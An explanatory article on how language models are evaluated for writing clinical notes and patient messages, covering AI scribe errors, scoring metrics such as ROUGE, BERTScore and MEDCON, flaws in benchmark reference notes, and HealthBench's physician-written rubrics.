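# Evaluating language models on clinical notes and patient communication: how the tests are built and what they show

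## The two tasks and what counts as a good result

A large language model is a computer program that has been trained on a very large body of text and writes by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. In medicine, people now use these models for two kinds of writing. One is the clinical note, the written record of a single visit that other clinicians will later rely on. The other is patient communication, which includes replies to patients' messages, plain-language explanations of records, and answers to the health questions people type into a chatbot. Researchers test the models on both and report very different error rates, partly because they define a good note or a good answer differently.

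### One consultation, from microphone to signature

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note for a clinician to check and sign. It works from the ordinary conversation, whereas older dictation software needed the clinician to speak the note aloud. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, divides the scribe's work into sound capture, transcription and drafting, followed by the clinician's review. Each stage works only from the output of the one before it, so an early mistake can reach the final record.

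Anna Reed, an invented patient aged 61, sees her doctor about a dry cough. She has had it for two weeks, it is worse at night, and she has no fever. Her husband had pneumonia last month. She takes ramipril, a blood-pressure tablet, and penicillin gives her a rash. The doctor listens to her chest and says it sounds clear, reads out her blood pressure, and glances at her ankles, which are not swollen. Ramipril can cause a dry cough, so the doctor tells her it is probably the reason for hers, replaces it with losartan, and asks for a blood test in two weeks. The doctor also tells her to come back at once if she becomes breathless or coughs up blood. On the way out they talk about her daughter's wedding.

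Many clinics write notes in the SOAP format, which has four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (findings), Assessment and Plan. A sound SOAP note for Anna might read:

- Subjective: dry cough for two weeks, worse at night, no fever. Takes ramipril 5 mg daily. Allergic to penicillin (rash).
- Objective: chest clear, blood pressure 132/78, no ankle swelling.
- Assessment: cough probably due to ramipril.
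- Plan: stop ramipril, start losartan 50 mg once daily. Blood test in two weeks. Return at once if breathless or coughing blood.

The scribe would struggle with the ankles on that list even if its software made no mistakes, because the doctor glanced at them but never mentioned them. Menz and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe with a camera on simulated medication histories, and it left out only 10 of 2,160 items. Noise and people talking over one another also damage the recording. When an interpreter is used, the recorded words may already be wrong. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), one commercial scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the note and another carried 12.

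Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into a transcript, choosing the words that best fit the signal. "Fifty milligrams" can come out as "fifteen". *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a Dutch-language cardiology clinic where the stomach medicine pantoprazole was transcribed as *plantenzorg*, which means plant care. The software also has to work out who is speaking, and if it gets that wrong, Anna's note may say that she had her husband's pneumonia. Clinicians quoted in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) had seen drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, and 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, the most common answer. Kuhn also cites work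 on home visits in which speech recognition did worse for Black patients than for White ones.

The language model now condenses the transcript into a note. It may drop the penicillin allergy, or turn "probably due to ramipril" into "due to ramipril". It may add that Anna has no chest pain, although nobody asked, because notes about coughs often contain that line. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns of another error, in which a patient's hypothetical remark becomes a confirmed diagnosis. The note will read smoothly in all of these cases, and Kuhn worries that a fluent draft discourages the careful checking it needs.

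The last step is the clinician's sign-off. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, the clinician who uses the scribe is accountable for what enters the record and must check the draft every time. A wrong dose is visible in the draft, but a doctor can notice a missing allergy only by remembering the conversation. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, point out that this gets harder when a clinician reviews notes after seeing several more patients. The NHS guidance allows a clinic to delete the recording and transcript after sign-off, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects privacy, but nobody can then compare the note with what was said.

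### Text written for patients

Five days later Anna writes through the patient portal, the clinic's secure website, to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A language model drafts a reply, and a clinician edits and sends it. The clinician can check only part of the draft against Anna's record. The record confirms that she now takes losartan, but the fact that ibuprofen and losartan together can strain the kidneys is general medical knowledge, which the clinician has to know or look up.

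Anna might instead open her note on the portal and find "ACE-inhibitor cough, U&E 2/52". A model can explain in plain language that the old tablet probably caused the cough and that she needs a blood test for her kidneys in two weeks. The note is the complete source for this task, so every statement in the explanation should trace back to it. Whether a professional reads the explanation first depends on how the clinic sets up the service. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites evidence that AI-written plain-language summaries in eye care improved patients' understanding.

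Or suppose Anna asked a chatbot about her cough instead of going to the doctor. No clinician sees the answer before she does, and there is no record to compare it with. The chatbot has only what she typed, and she may not have thought to mention ramipril. If the answer is wrong, only Anna is in a position to catch it, and she asked because she needed help. *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* reported that such misuse topped a 2026 list of health-technology hazards.

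The missing safeguards also change how testers have to work. A reviewer can check a clinical note against the transcript line by line, but before judging a chatbot's answer, someone has to decide what a good answer would be. This usually means asking physicians to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for that one question.

### The qualities that testers score

Accuracy means that every statement agrees with the source or, where there is no source, with medical knowledge. It also covers how certain a statement sounds. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared scribe drafts with the notes clinicians filed and found that some corrections changed "due to" to "likely due to".

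A note is complete when nothing important is missing, and most disagreements about completeness are over what counts as important. Anna's allergy clearly belongs in her note. Her husband's pneumonia is harder to judge. One doctor would include it as a possible source of infection, while another would leave it out once Anna's chest sounded clear. A test needs a way to settle such cases, and two reasonable reviewers can settle them differently.

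Concision can conflict with completeness. A note that repeats the whole conversation omits nothing but wastes the next reader's time. Organisation means putting facts where a reader will look for them. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha and colleagues (2025) found errors in SOAP structure in three of six products. Clarity depends on the reader, since a colleague would understand "ACE-inhibitor cough" but Anna would not.

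Kuhn summarises a comparison of 97 visits in which scribe notes were more thorough and better organised than specialists' own notes, but also wordier and more prone to hallucination (statements the source does not support). A single total score would hide these differences.

Text for patients is also judged on empathy, asking for missing context, and sending people to urgent care when they need it. An empathetic reply acknowledges the person as well as the question. Asking for missing context matters most for chatbots. A good answer to Anna's late-night question would ask which medicines she takes, because the likely diagnosis depends on them. Sending people to urgent care can matter more than everything else. If Anna adds that her lips have begun to swell, she may be having a dangerous reaction to ramipril, and the answer should tell her to get emergency help immediately. A chatbot that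 sends everyone with a cough to the emergency department would never miss such a case, so a fair test must also include people who can safely stay at home.

Testers choose from these qualities to suit the text. *MedHELM*, a collection of medical tests from Stanford University's CRFM research centre, includes a worked example in which a model writes a discharge summary for a patient in at most 120 words. The grader gives 0 to 5 points each for faithfulness to the source, completeness, safety, clarity and conciseness, but does not score empathy.

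### Four classes of error

Auditors who count mistakes rather than rate overall quality need names for the types of mistake. These names usually come from *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose et al., 2025). The definitions below follow Biro and colleagues, who applied that system to two commercial AI scribes.

| Class | Meaning | In Anna's note |
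|---|---|---|
| Omission | Key information is missing | No mention of the penicillin allergy |
| Addition | Inappropriate or irrelevant information that the model has added | "No chest pain", though nobody asked |
| Wrong output | Incorrect information | Losartan 15 mg in place of 50 mg |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | Correct, but out of place in a clinical note | The daughter's wedding, under Subjective |

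Hose and colleagues tried the scheme on both tasks. In chatbot answers to 27 patient questions they found 45 errors, 42% of them omissions, and rated a quarter of the errors as highly significant for the patient's care. For a scribe they found 66 errors over 11 visits. Omissions made up 83%, and they rated none of the errors as highly significant. (The scribe figures match those for one of the two products in Biro and colleagues' paper, so the two papers probably describe the same test and should not count twice.)

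The error classes overlap. What many researchers call a hallucination may be classed as an addition or a wrong output. If the allergy appears under Plan, one auditor will record misplaced text and another will record an omission from Subjective. Some mistakes do not fit any class. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe a consultation in which the clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion. Notes from two products recorded the splint as already applied, an error the researchers could not place in any published class.

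### Precision, recall and agreement

Suppose Anna's consultation established 12 facts that belong in the note, and the draft contains 10 statements, 9 of them correct and each matching a different one of those facts. Precision is the share of the draft's statements that are correct, here 9 out of 10, or 90%, and hallucinations lower it. Recall is the share of the 12 facts that the draft includes, here 9 out of 12, or 75%, and omissions lower it.

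The same two measures apply to people or programs that look for errors. A physician on Fox and colleagues' team reviewed 21 of the errors their automated checker had reported and confirmed 20, a precision of 95%. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires knowing which errors the checker missed.

When two people grade the same notes, testers want to know how far they agree. For yes-or-no judgements and other categories the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

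κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two reviewers each flag 10 notes out of 100 as faulty, they might give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. Reviewers who flagged 10 notes each at random would agree on about 82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The eight people who sorted clinicians' edits for Guo and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.568, which the researchers called moderate, even after rounds of joint practice.

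For scores on a scale, testers use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the notes. Different versions of it can give quite different results. Suppose one reviewer gives three notes 2, 3 and 4 points and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The "consistency" version is 1 because the reviewers' scores differ by the same amount on every note, but the "absolute agreement" version is 0.67 because the scores never match. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat such a gap as a sign of a systematic difference between raters.

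### Cases, answer key and grader

Tests draw their cases from different sources. Guo and colleagues used 200 real visits, which are as messy as ordinary practice but hard to share because of privacy rules. Biro and colleagues turned 11 real visits into scripts, which a medical resident and a researcher read aloud to the scribes. Fox and colleagues combined recordings of doctors with actor patients, American clinic encounters, and scenarios they wrote themselves, some with deliberate traps. Scripts let researchers test several products on exactly the same conversation, but the speech is tidier than in most clinics.

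The test also needs an answer key. One option is a reference note that a person wrote or edited for the same visit, but a draft can then lose marks for including a true detail that the person left out. Checking against the transcript avoids this problem, but the transcript can also lack relevant details, such as Anna's ankles. Guo and colleagues in effect used the clinician's final version, which only reveals problems the clinician noticed.

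Finally, the grader may be a clinician, a program that counts shared words, or another language model. Human graders differ in how much help they have as well as in their training. The residents in Biro and colleagues' test checked drafts based on conversations they had read aloud from a script themselves. That gave them much more help than a doctor has when signing the morning's notes at lunchtime.

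## Consultations paired with reference notes, and automatic scoring

The easiest way to test note-writing is to collect consultations that already have a reference note, give a model only the transcript, and have a program compare the model's draft with the reference. Nobody has to read the drafts, so a team can rescore every note each time it changes the model. *Measuring the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes* (Dahlberg, Käenniemi and colleagues, 2026) found 37 studies of AI-generated notes in an April 2025 search and reported that scores based on shared words were the most common. These scores are only as good as the reference notes, and a 2026 audit found material faults in every reference note it checked.

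### The public collections

Clinics rarely record visits, and medical privacy makes the few recordings hard to share. Companies that sell documentation software hold large collections, but these are private. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) lists one at the speech-software company Nuance with about 802,000 real visits. Outsiders cannot test their models on it, so researchers have made up visits, either acted or written, that anyone may use.

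For *PriMock57*, Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022) recorded 57 mock consultations in British primary care. They gave each of the 57 actors a card with a patient's background, symptoms and medicines, and the actors spoke to seven clinicians over telemedicine software. The calls took place in an office with background noise and lasted nine minutes on average. After each call, the clinician wrote a SOAP note, usually a terse one. A note about hearing loss contains the line "No Pmhx of note", meaning no important past medical history.

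ACI-Bench is larger, with 207 American visits. A doctor and a lay volunteer acted out 112 of them from a list of symptoms. Medical experts scripted the other 95, in which the doctor also gives spoken commands to a virtual assistant or dictates to a scribe. Software drafted the reference notes, and medical scribes or physicians corrected them. The visits began as marketing demonstrations, and the notes contained realistic details, such as blood pressures, that nobody had said aloud. Four annotators marked this unsupported text, and the team deleted it.

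*BRIDGE* (2025) reports that annotators with medical backgrounds created MTS-Dialog by writing conversations to fit real, anonymised notes. The dataset has 1,701 pairs, but most cover only one section of a note. *Exploring Robustness in Doctor-Patient Conversation Summarization* (2024) sorted 200 test items by SOAP section and counted 175 as Subjective, 18 as Assessment or Plan and 7 as Objective. A high score on MTS-Dialog therefore mostly shows that a model can write up a patient's history.

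| Collection | Contents | Average conversation, in words (approx.) | Average note, in words (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTS-Dialog | 1,701 short exchanges, written to fit real notes | 142 | 48 |
| PriMock57 | 57 consultations between clinicians and actors | 1,489 | 161 |
| ACI-Bench | 207 acted or scripted visits | 1,302 | 490 |

The 2023 MEDIQA-Chat competition used two of these collections and drew seventeen teams (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of the MEDIQA-Chat 2023 Shared Tasks*). Its three tasks were to write a single section of a note from an MTS-Dialog exchange, to write a whole note from an ACI-Bench visit, and to invent a conversation from a note to provide extra training data. *Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Ahmed and Sadeque, 2026) reports that an entry based on GPT-4, with a few example notes in its instructions, ranked first.

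### What acted visits lose

Yim and colleagues compared 20 acted visits from ACI-Bench with 163 real family-medicine visits and found the acted ones tidier. The real conversations averaged 141 sentences and the ACI-Bench ones 80. Only 34% of the sentences in the real conversations contributed to the note, against 49% in ACI-Bench, so a model has less small talk and repetition to discard in the test than it would in a clinic. In ACI-Bench, 43% of note sentences came straight from a question and its answer, the easiest kind of exchange to summarise, against 15% for the real visits.

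Real clinicians also write down things that nobody said. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, recorded 45 real rehabilitation sessions and collected the notes that the therapists wrote afterwards. Five language models classified each of the 862 statements in the notes as supported or unsupported by the transcript, and the majority vote was "unsupported" for 475. These included observations of how a patient walked and measurements of how far. Rehabilitation is probably an extreme case, since so much of the work is physical, but every examination produces some findings that nobody says aloud. ACI-Bench cannot test whether a model's notes include such findings, because its makers deleted the text that went beyond the conversation.

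PriMock57 keeps more of the messiness of real consultations, with real voices, several accents and office noise. But most of the actors were between 25 and 45, and each call had only one clinician and one patient, so the dataset cannot reproduce the crowded consulting room that British general practitioners blamed most often for scribe errors.

### ROUGE and the missing "denies"

ROUGE is a family of scores that count the words two texts share. The simplest version, ROUGE-1 recall, is the share of the reference note's words that also appear in the draft:

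ROUGE-1 recall = Σ min(count in draft, count in reference) / Σ count in reference

The sums run over every different word in the reference. Taking the smaller count means that a draft gains nothing by repeating a word. ROUGE-1 precision divides the same total by the number of words in the draft, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A draft that copied most of the conversation might have a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1, giving an F1 of only 0.18. ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

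Suppose a doctor asks a patient about chest pain, and the 160-word reference note includes "Patient denies chest pain." A model's draft, also 160 words, shares 120 words with the reference, including that whole sentence, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 120/160, or 0.750. If the draft instead said "Patient reports chest pain," it would share one word fewer, and its recall would be 119/160, or 0.744. The next doctor would read the opposite of what the patient said, but the score would fall by less than 0.01.

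"Patient without chest pain" is correct, but it also loses one shared word and scores 0.744, so ROUGE-1 cannot separate a harmless synonym from a dangerous reversal. ROUGE-2 falls further, because one changed word breaks two word pairs, but it falls equally for both sentences. Clinical shorthand makes this worse. If a model writes "No significant past medical history" where the PriMock57 clinician wrote "No Pmhx of note", the two lines share only the word "no".

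### Scores that look past the exact words

BERTScore is designed to give credit for synonyms. A language model turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. The program finds the closest draft word for each reference word and averages the similarities to get recall. It then finds the closest reference word for each draft word and averages those similarities to get precision, and combines the two into F1.

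This helps with "without", but "denies" and "reports" are also used in similar ways, since both appear between a patient and a symptom. If their similarity is 0.80 and the three unchanged words match at 0.95, the false sentence scores 0.91, and the difference almost disappears in a whole note. BERTScore values also fall in a narrow range. In the PriMock57 baselines of 2022, a "note" made of 15 random transcript sentences scored 0.78, and the best model, trained on 8,000 real transcripts and notes, scored 0.81. The language model behind BERTScore can usually process only 512 word-pieces at a time, so Yim and colleagues had to apply it to parts of each note separately.

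ACI-Bench introduced MEDCON, which compares the medical concepts in a generated note with those in the reference note. A program looks up the terms in each note in the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical vocabulary that groups different names for the same thing, so "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" count as one concept. MEDCON is the F1 score of the two sets of concepts, restricted to groups such as drugs, disorders and anatomy.

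MEDCON finds the concept "chest pain" in both "denies chest pain" and "reports chest pain", so the two sentences score the same. Yim and colleagues note that the concepts carry no assertion status, meaning no record of whether the note affirms or denies them. Hossain and colleagues point out that the groups of concepts MEDCON counts also leave out procedures and activities, which make up most of a therapist's note.

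Claim-level scoring can catch the reversal. A language model splits both notes into single-fact claims, so "Dry cough for two weeks, worse at night, no fever" becomes three claims. In FactEHR, the version that Hossain and colleagues used, the model first discards any claim that the note it came from does not support, so that a bad split does not affect the score. The model then judges whether each remaining claim is supported by the other note. Recall is the share of reference claims that the draft supports, and precision is the share of draft claims that the reference supports. If the reference contains "Patient denies chest pain" and the draft reports chest pain, neither claim is supported by the other note, so both numbers fall. However, the score depends on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong.

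### ACI-Bench scores from 2023 to 2026

Yim and colleagues published the first ACI-Bench results in 2023, on 40 test visits. These are the main ones for whole notes, as F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole transcript | 32.8 | 30.6 | 55.7 |
| Reuse the note from the most similar training visit | 43.9 | 40.5 | 33.3 |
| BART, an older and smaller model, trained further on ACI-Bench | 53.5 | 48.6 | 48.2 |
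| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 47.4 | 42.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4 | 51.8 | 46.0 | 57.8 |

The models tested are now outdated, but two crude methods still show a weakness in automatic scoring, since they scored close to the language models on some metrics with notes a clinician would reject. Reusing another patient's note came within two points of ChatGPT on ROUGE-L, because clinical notes share many headings and stock phrases. Copying out the transcript nearly matched GPT-4 on MEDCON, because the conversation mentions most of the concepts in the note. BART also beat GPT-4 on ROUGE. Yim and colleagues attributed this to BART having learned the section headings and phrases of the ACI-Bench notes in training, while GPT-4 captured more of the clinical facts.

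Later work has mostly raised the scores through better models or more elaborate procedures. Ahmed and Sadeque trained small open models on MTS-Dialog, and the best, Llama3-8B, beat the earlier leader on both ROUGE and BERTScore. They also asked a physician to rate some of the notes. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) tested frontier models, with and without a reasoning step before writing, on a set of cases that included 66 from ACI-Bench and 10 from PriMock57. It averaged seven overlap and similarity scores and also used ratings from two language models. Hossain and colleagues cite it as evidence that reasoning can make SOAP notes worse. But all seven scores measure closeness to one reference note, so a drop in their average could partly reflect a change in style.

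Their own study, from September 2026, used the same 40 test visits as the 2023 paper. It tested a way of restoring facts that a draft had left out:

1. A model drafts a note from the transcript.
2. A model extracts the clinical concepts from the transcript into a knowledge graph, a structured list of concepts and the lines where they occur.
3. A program finds the concepts that are missing from the draft.
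4. A model revises the draft, adding each missing concept if the quoted lines support it.

On ACI-Bench the researchers tested three open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The revision raised claim-level recall in every case, by 2.0 to 5.8 points, and MEDCON recall by 2.2 to 5.0 points. The best model, Qwen3-235B, went from 83.5% to 86.1% of the reference note's claims. (The 2023 MEDCON figures are F1, so they are not comparable with these recall figures.)

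The choice of score also matters for the drafts before revision. The researchers tested two sets of instructions, one of which included two complete ACI-Bench visits with their notes. With that set, Qwen3-235B's MEDCON recall rose from 60.4% to 68.1%, but its claim-level recall rose only from 82.9% to 83.5%. The sets differ in other ways too, but the examples seem to have mainly taught the model to use the same terms as the reference notes.

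On the 45 real rehabilitation sessions, claim-level recall of the models' first drafts was between 17% and 43%, compared with 77% to 83% on ACI-Bench. The 43% came from GPT-5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, which was not run on ACI-Bench because of the cost. The therapists' notes contained about 19 claims each and the models' notes about 37. If each reference claim matched one draft claim, even a draft with all 19 could not have a precision much above 50%.

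Hossain and colleagues give precision only for these real sessions. With their own instructions, averaged over four models, claim-level precision fell from 26.3% to 22.0% after revision and F1 fell from 26.8% to 25.4%. But when a language model checked the 4,703 added claims against the transcripts, it found support for 75% of them. The patient or therapist had apparently said these things and the therapist had chosen not to write them down. The other quarter may have been invented, or the checking model may have been wrong, and the researchers could not tell which. The revision also recovered only about one claim per note.

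### How well the scores track quality

Dahlberg and colleagues tested the common scores by altering notes from synthetic cases in known ways and measuring how each score changed. Word-overlap scores fell when the researchers deleted or changed facts, but also when they rephrased a sentence without changing its meaning. Similarity scores such as BERTScore, and language models acting as evaluators, were less affected by rephrasing and still responded to relevant changes, though their performance varied with the model and the language.

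A drop in score is easy to interpret when the researcher caused it by deleting text. In practice, a tester has a single draft in the model's own words, and a low score can reflect both different wording and real errors. Wording alone can lower the score a lot. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports a check in which researchers rephrased correct answers to medical questions and scored them against the originals. The average word-overlap F1 was 0.47, and it rose only to 0.53 when they added synonym dictionaries and reduced words to their basic forms.

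Some researchers still defend ROUGE. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* used ROUGE-1 recall, arguing that medications, findings and diagnoses usually appear in exact terms, that the score can handle a whole note at once, and that it has correlated reasonably well with human judgement on long clinical texts. But *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025), which used data from more than 21,000 real visits, found that automated scores often fail to match physicians' preferences.

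Both can be true, because a score may rank a very poor system below a good one, which is enough to produce a correlation, and still be useless for choosing between two good drafts, the choice testers mostly face today. Dahlberg and colleagues recommend using similarity scores together with a language-model evaluator for large test sets, with people checking selected cases.

### Errors in the answer key

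All of these scores, except checks against the transcript, depend on the reference note being right. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) raised early doubts about this for ACI-Bench, reporting that the benchmark's reference notes varied markedly in format, style and quality, especially in the Assessment and Plan.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked the reference notes in PriMock57 and ACI-Bench against the consultation transcripts. They needed error-free notes to test language models as graders, and had planned to use these.

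In the first of the audit's two steps, a language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. Three further model checks looked for unsupported facts, for trivial or missing facts, and for anything from outside the transcript. The team dropped a consultation if its list still failed after one revision, which left 53 of the 57 PriMock57 consultations and 45 of a sample of 48 from ACI-Bench. With the first set of instructions, 19 of the PriMock57 lists failed, partly because the model had turned garbled words in the transcripts of real speech into confident facts. The team corrected its method three times to reduce the number of dropped PriMock57 consultations to four.

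Second, a model compared each reference note with the transcript and the list of facts. Its instructions told it not to penalise valid paraphrase. It recorded every discrepancy and marked it as material if it could change how a reader understood or managed the patient. Every one of the 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy:

| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
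|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the note | 310 | 185 |
| Error in the note | 139 | 57 |
| Statement the transcript does not support | 60 | 42 |
| Doubt turned into certainty | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |
| Average per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |

In one case the clinician says "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note records a definite diagnosis.

The 100% figure deserves some suspicion because one model did the auditing under a strict rule, and the researchers, who also sell evaluation tools, put more weight on the number of discrepancies than on the share of notes affected. They tested the first step on 27 consultations they had written themselves, and the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their own lists. This shows that the model overlooks very little, but not whether it reports too much. Its lists were far longer than the human ones, with 42 required facts per consultation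 against 24, until the team cut them down to a core.

Some of the ACI-Bench discrepancies may also be deliberate. When Yim and colleagues deleted unsupported text, they kept details whose removal would have damaged the note, such as the patient's age or the "type II" in "diabetes type II". A strict auditor could still flag these as unsupported.

The missing facts need the most careful reading, because a good note leaves things out. A general practitioner with ten minutes per patient writes for a colleague who wants the problem, the reasoning and the plan. The doctor can omit normal answers to routine questions, facts already in the patient's record, and explanations given during the consultation. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether facts from the conversation appear in the note is a stricter standard than good documentation, and that PriMock57's notes are terse by design,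 which inflates the count of missing facts.

But brevity can justify only the missing facts. Even if every omission were sensible, the PriMock57 notes would still contain 256 material errors, unsupported statements and doubts written as certainties (4.8 per note), and the ACI-Bench notes would contain 135 (3.0 per note). Some omissions would also be hard to defend, since the researchers' rules counted drug allergies and warnings about when to seek urgent help as critical.

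These faults penalize drafts that are more accurate than the reference. A draft loses precision for recording an allergy that the reference lacks, but would lose nothing by leaving it out. If the reference gives a wrong dose, a draft with the right dose loses marks. The faults affect comparisons between models less than absolute scores, since every model is scored against the same references, but a model that writes in the same clipped style as the references has an advantage over one that writes fuller and more accurate notes.

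One remedy is to build the answer key from the transcript, as Fox and colleagues went on to do. But a transcript leaves out whatever nobody says aloud, and Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of this on the rehabilitation sessions. Qwen3-235B's first drafts contained about 39% of the claims in the therapists' notes. They contained 64% of the claims that the transcript supported and 17% of those it did not, such as how steadily a patient walked. The overall recall of 39% therefore understates how much the model captured of what was said, because much of what it missed was never spoken.

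## Conversation benchmarks scored with physicians' rubrics

When a patient asks a chatbot about a cough, there is no transcript to check the answer against, and two good answers may share very few words. HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in May 2025, deals with both problems by giving every conversation its own rubric. Physicians wrote the rubrics, and a language model grades each answer against them. OpenAI has since published a version for clinicians' work and a separate test for mental health.

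### How HealthBench works

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten criteria per conversation. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model writes one reply. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of the task, "to provide the best possible response to the user's last message".

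According to *Medmarks* (2026), a paper on a suite of medical benchmarks, a language model wrote most of the conversations, based on types of situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians who were trying to provoke bad answers, and from HealthSearchQA, Google's collection of commonly searched health questions. The team kept conversations that were relevant, realistic and self-consistent, and physicians then wrote the rubrics.

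The conversations fall into seven themes. The counts below come from *HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' documentation for a free version of the test that anyone can run.

| Theme | Conversations | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fits the advice to local resources and diseases |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Handles ambiguous symptoms and unsettled evidence |
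| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Matches the user's level of knowledge |
| Context seeking | 594 | Notices missing information and asks for it |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Recognises an emergency and directs the user to care |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Completes structured work, such as clinical documentation |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives as much detail as the user needs |

Clinical documentation is only part of HealthBench's "health data tasks" theme, which makes up less than a tenth of the test. A high score is therefore mainly evidence of how well a model answers questions, and little evidence of how well it writes notes.

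A criterion is a statement that a reply either meets or does not meet, such as "asks which medicines the user takes". Physicians gave each one between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes: completeness (39% of criteria), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) and instruction following (4%). There is no separate axis for empathy.

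The grader is a language model that reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets that criterion. It repeats this for each criterion, so one conversation can take 10 to 20 gradings. This is more work than asking for a few overall marks, but anyone can look up where a reply lost points.

The score for a conversation is:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / sum of all positive points

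Suppose Anna tells the chatbot about her cough but does not mention ramipril. The reply tells her when to seek emergency care and when to see a doctor. It never asks about her medicines, and it suggests that she take any antibiotics left over from an earlier illness. An invented rubric might mark it like this:

| Criterion | Points available | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which medicines she takes | +8 | No | 0 |
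| Says to get emergency care if her lips swell or she cannot breathe | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Says to see a doctor if the cough persists | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Suggests leftover antibiotics | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The score is (7 + 5 − 6) / (8 + 7 + 5) = 6/20, or 30%. The denominator excludes negative points, so a perfect reply scores 100%, and a reply that only recommended the antibiotics would score −30%. Without the antibiotic recommendation, the chatbot's reply would score 60%.

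Anna is allergic to penicillin, but the reply would score 70% if it had kept the suggestion and also asked about her medicines. Under this formula, good advice can outweigh dangerous advice.

The overall result is the average over all conversations. The scoring program in Inspect Evals also resamples the conversations at random 1,000 times and recalculates the average each time, which shows how much the result depends on which conversations are in the test.

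OpenAI also published two subsets. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 standard criteria, which several physicians validated. These criteria cover critical behaviours such as sending people to emergency care. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations on which the models of early 2025 did badly. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 32%.

### The first results

In the original 2025 tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and o3 60%. All three models are now old, but their weaknesses on the test are still useful to know.

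Models were weak on completeness, the axis with the most criteria. A model can lose these points without writing anything false. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, identifies emergencies and context seeking as the themes where models remained unreliable, and Anna's question depends on both.

The survey also reports that performance fell by a third when Arora and colleagues had a model answer the same question several times and counted only the lowest-scoring reply. This measure is called worst-at-k, where k is the number of replies, and even occasional failures can lower it a lot. If a model sends a person with swelling lips to emergency care in 95% of its replies, a batch of 16 replies will contain at least one failure 56% of the time. Some of the drop probably comes from grading errors, because choosing the lowest score also picks out replies that the grader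 marked too harshly.

Physicians answered some of the questions too, and their scores were low:

| Who wrote the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 13% |
| Physicians with replies from September 2024 models | 31% |
| Physicians with replies from April 2025 models | 48% |
| April 2025 models alone | 49% |

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that physicians improved the 2024 models' replies by editing them, but that their edits no longer improved the 2025 models' replies.

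Physicians can score 13% and still give good advice. They rarely write long replies to strangers, and a short answer loses points on a rubric that devotes 39% of its criteria to completeness, even if the answer is sound. A doctor in a clinic can also ask a question and wait for the reply. Checking by a physician may be useful despite the 48% score, because a physician might remove one dangerous sentence in a hundred replies and barely change the average.

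These results all depend on the grader, which was GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's original tests. Arora and colleagues compared its judgments with those of physicians on the same replies, and The Decoder reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

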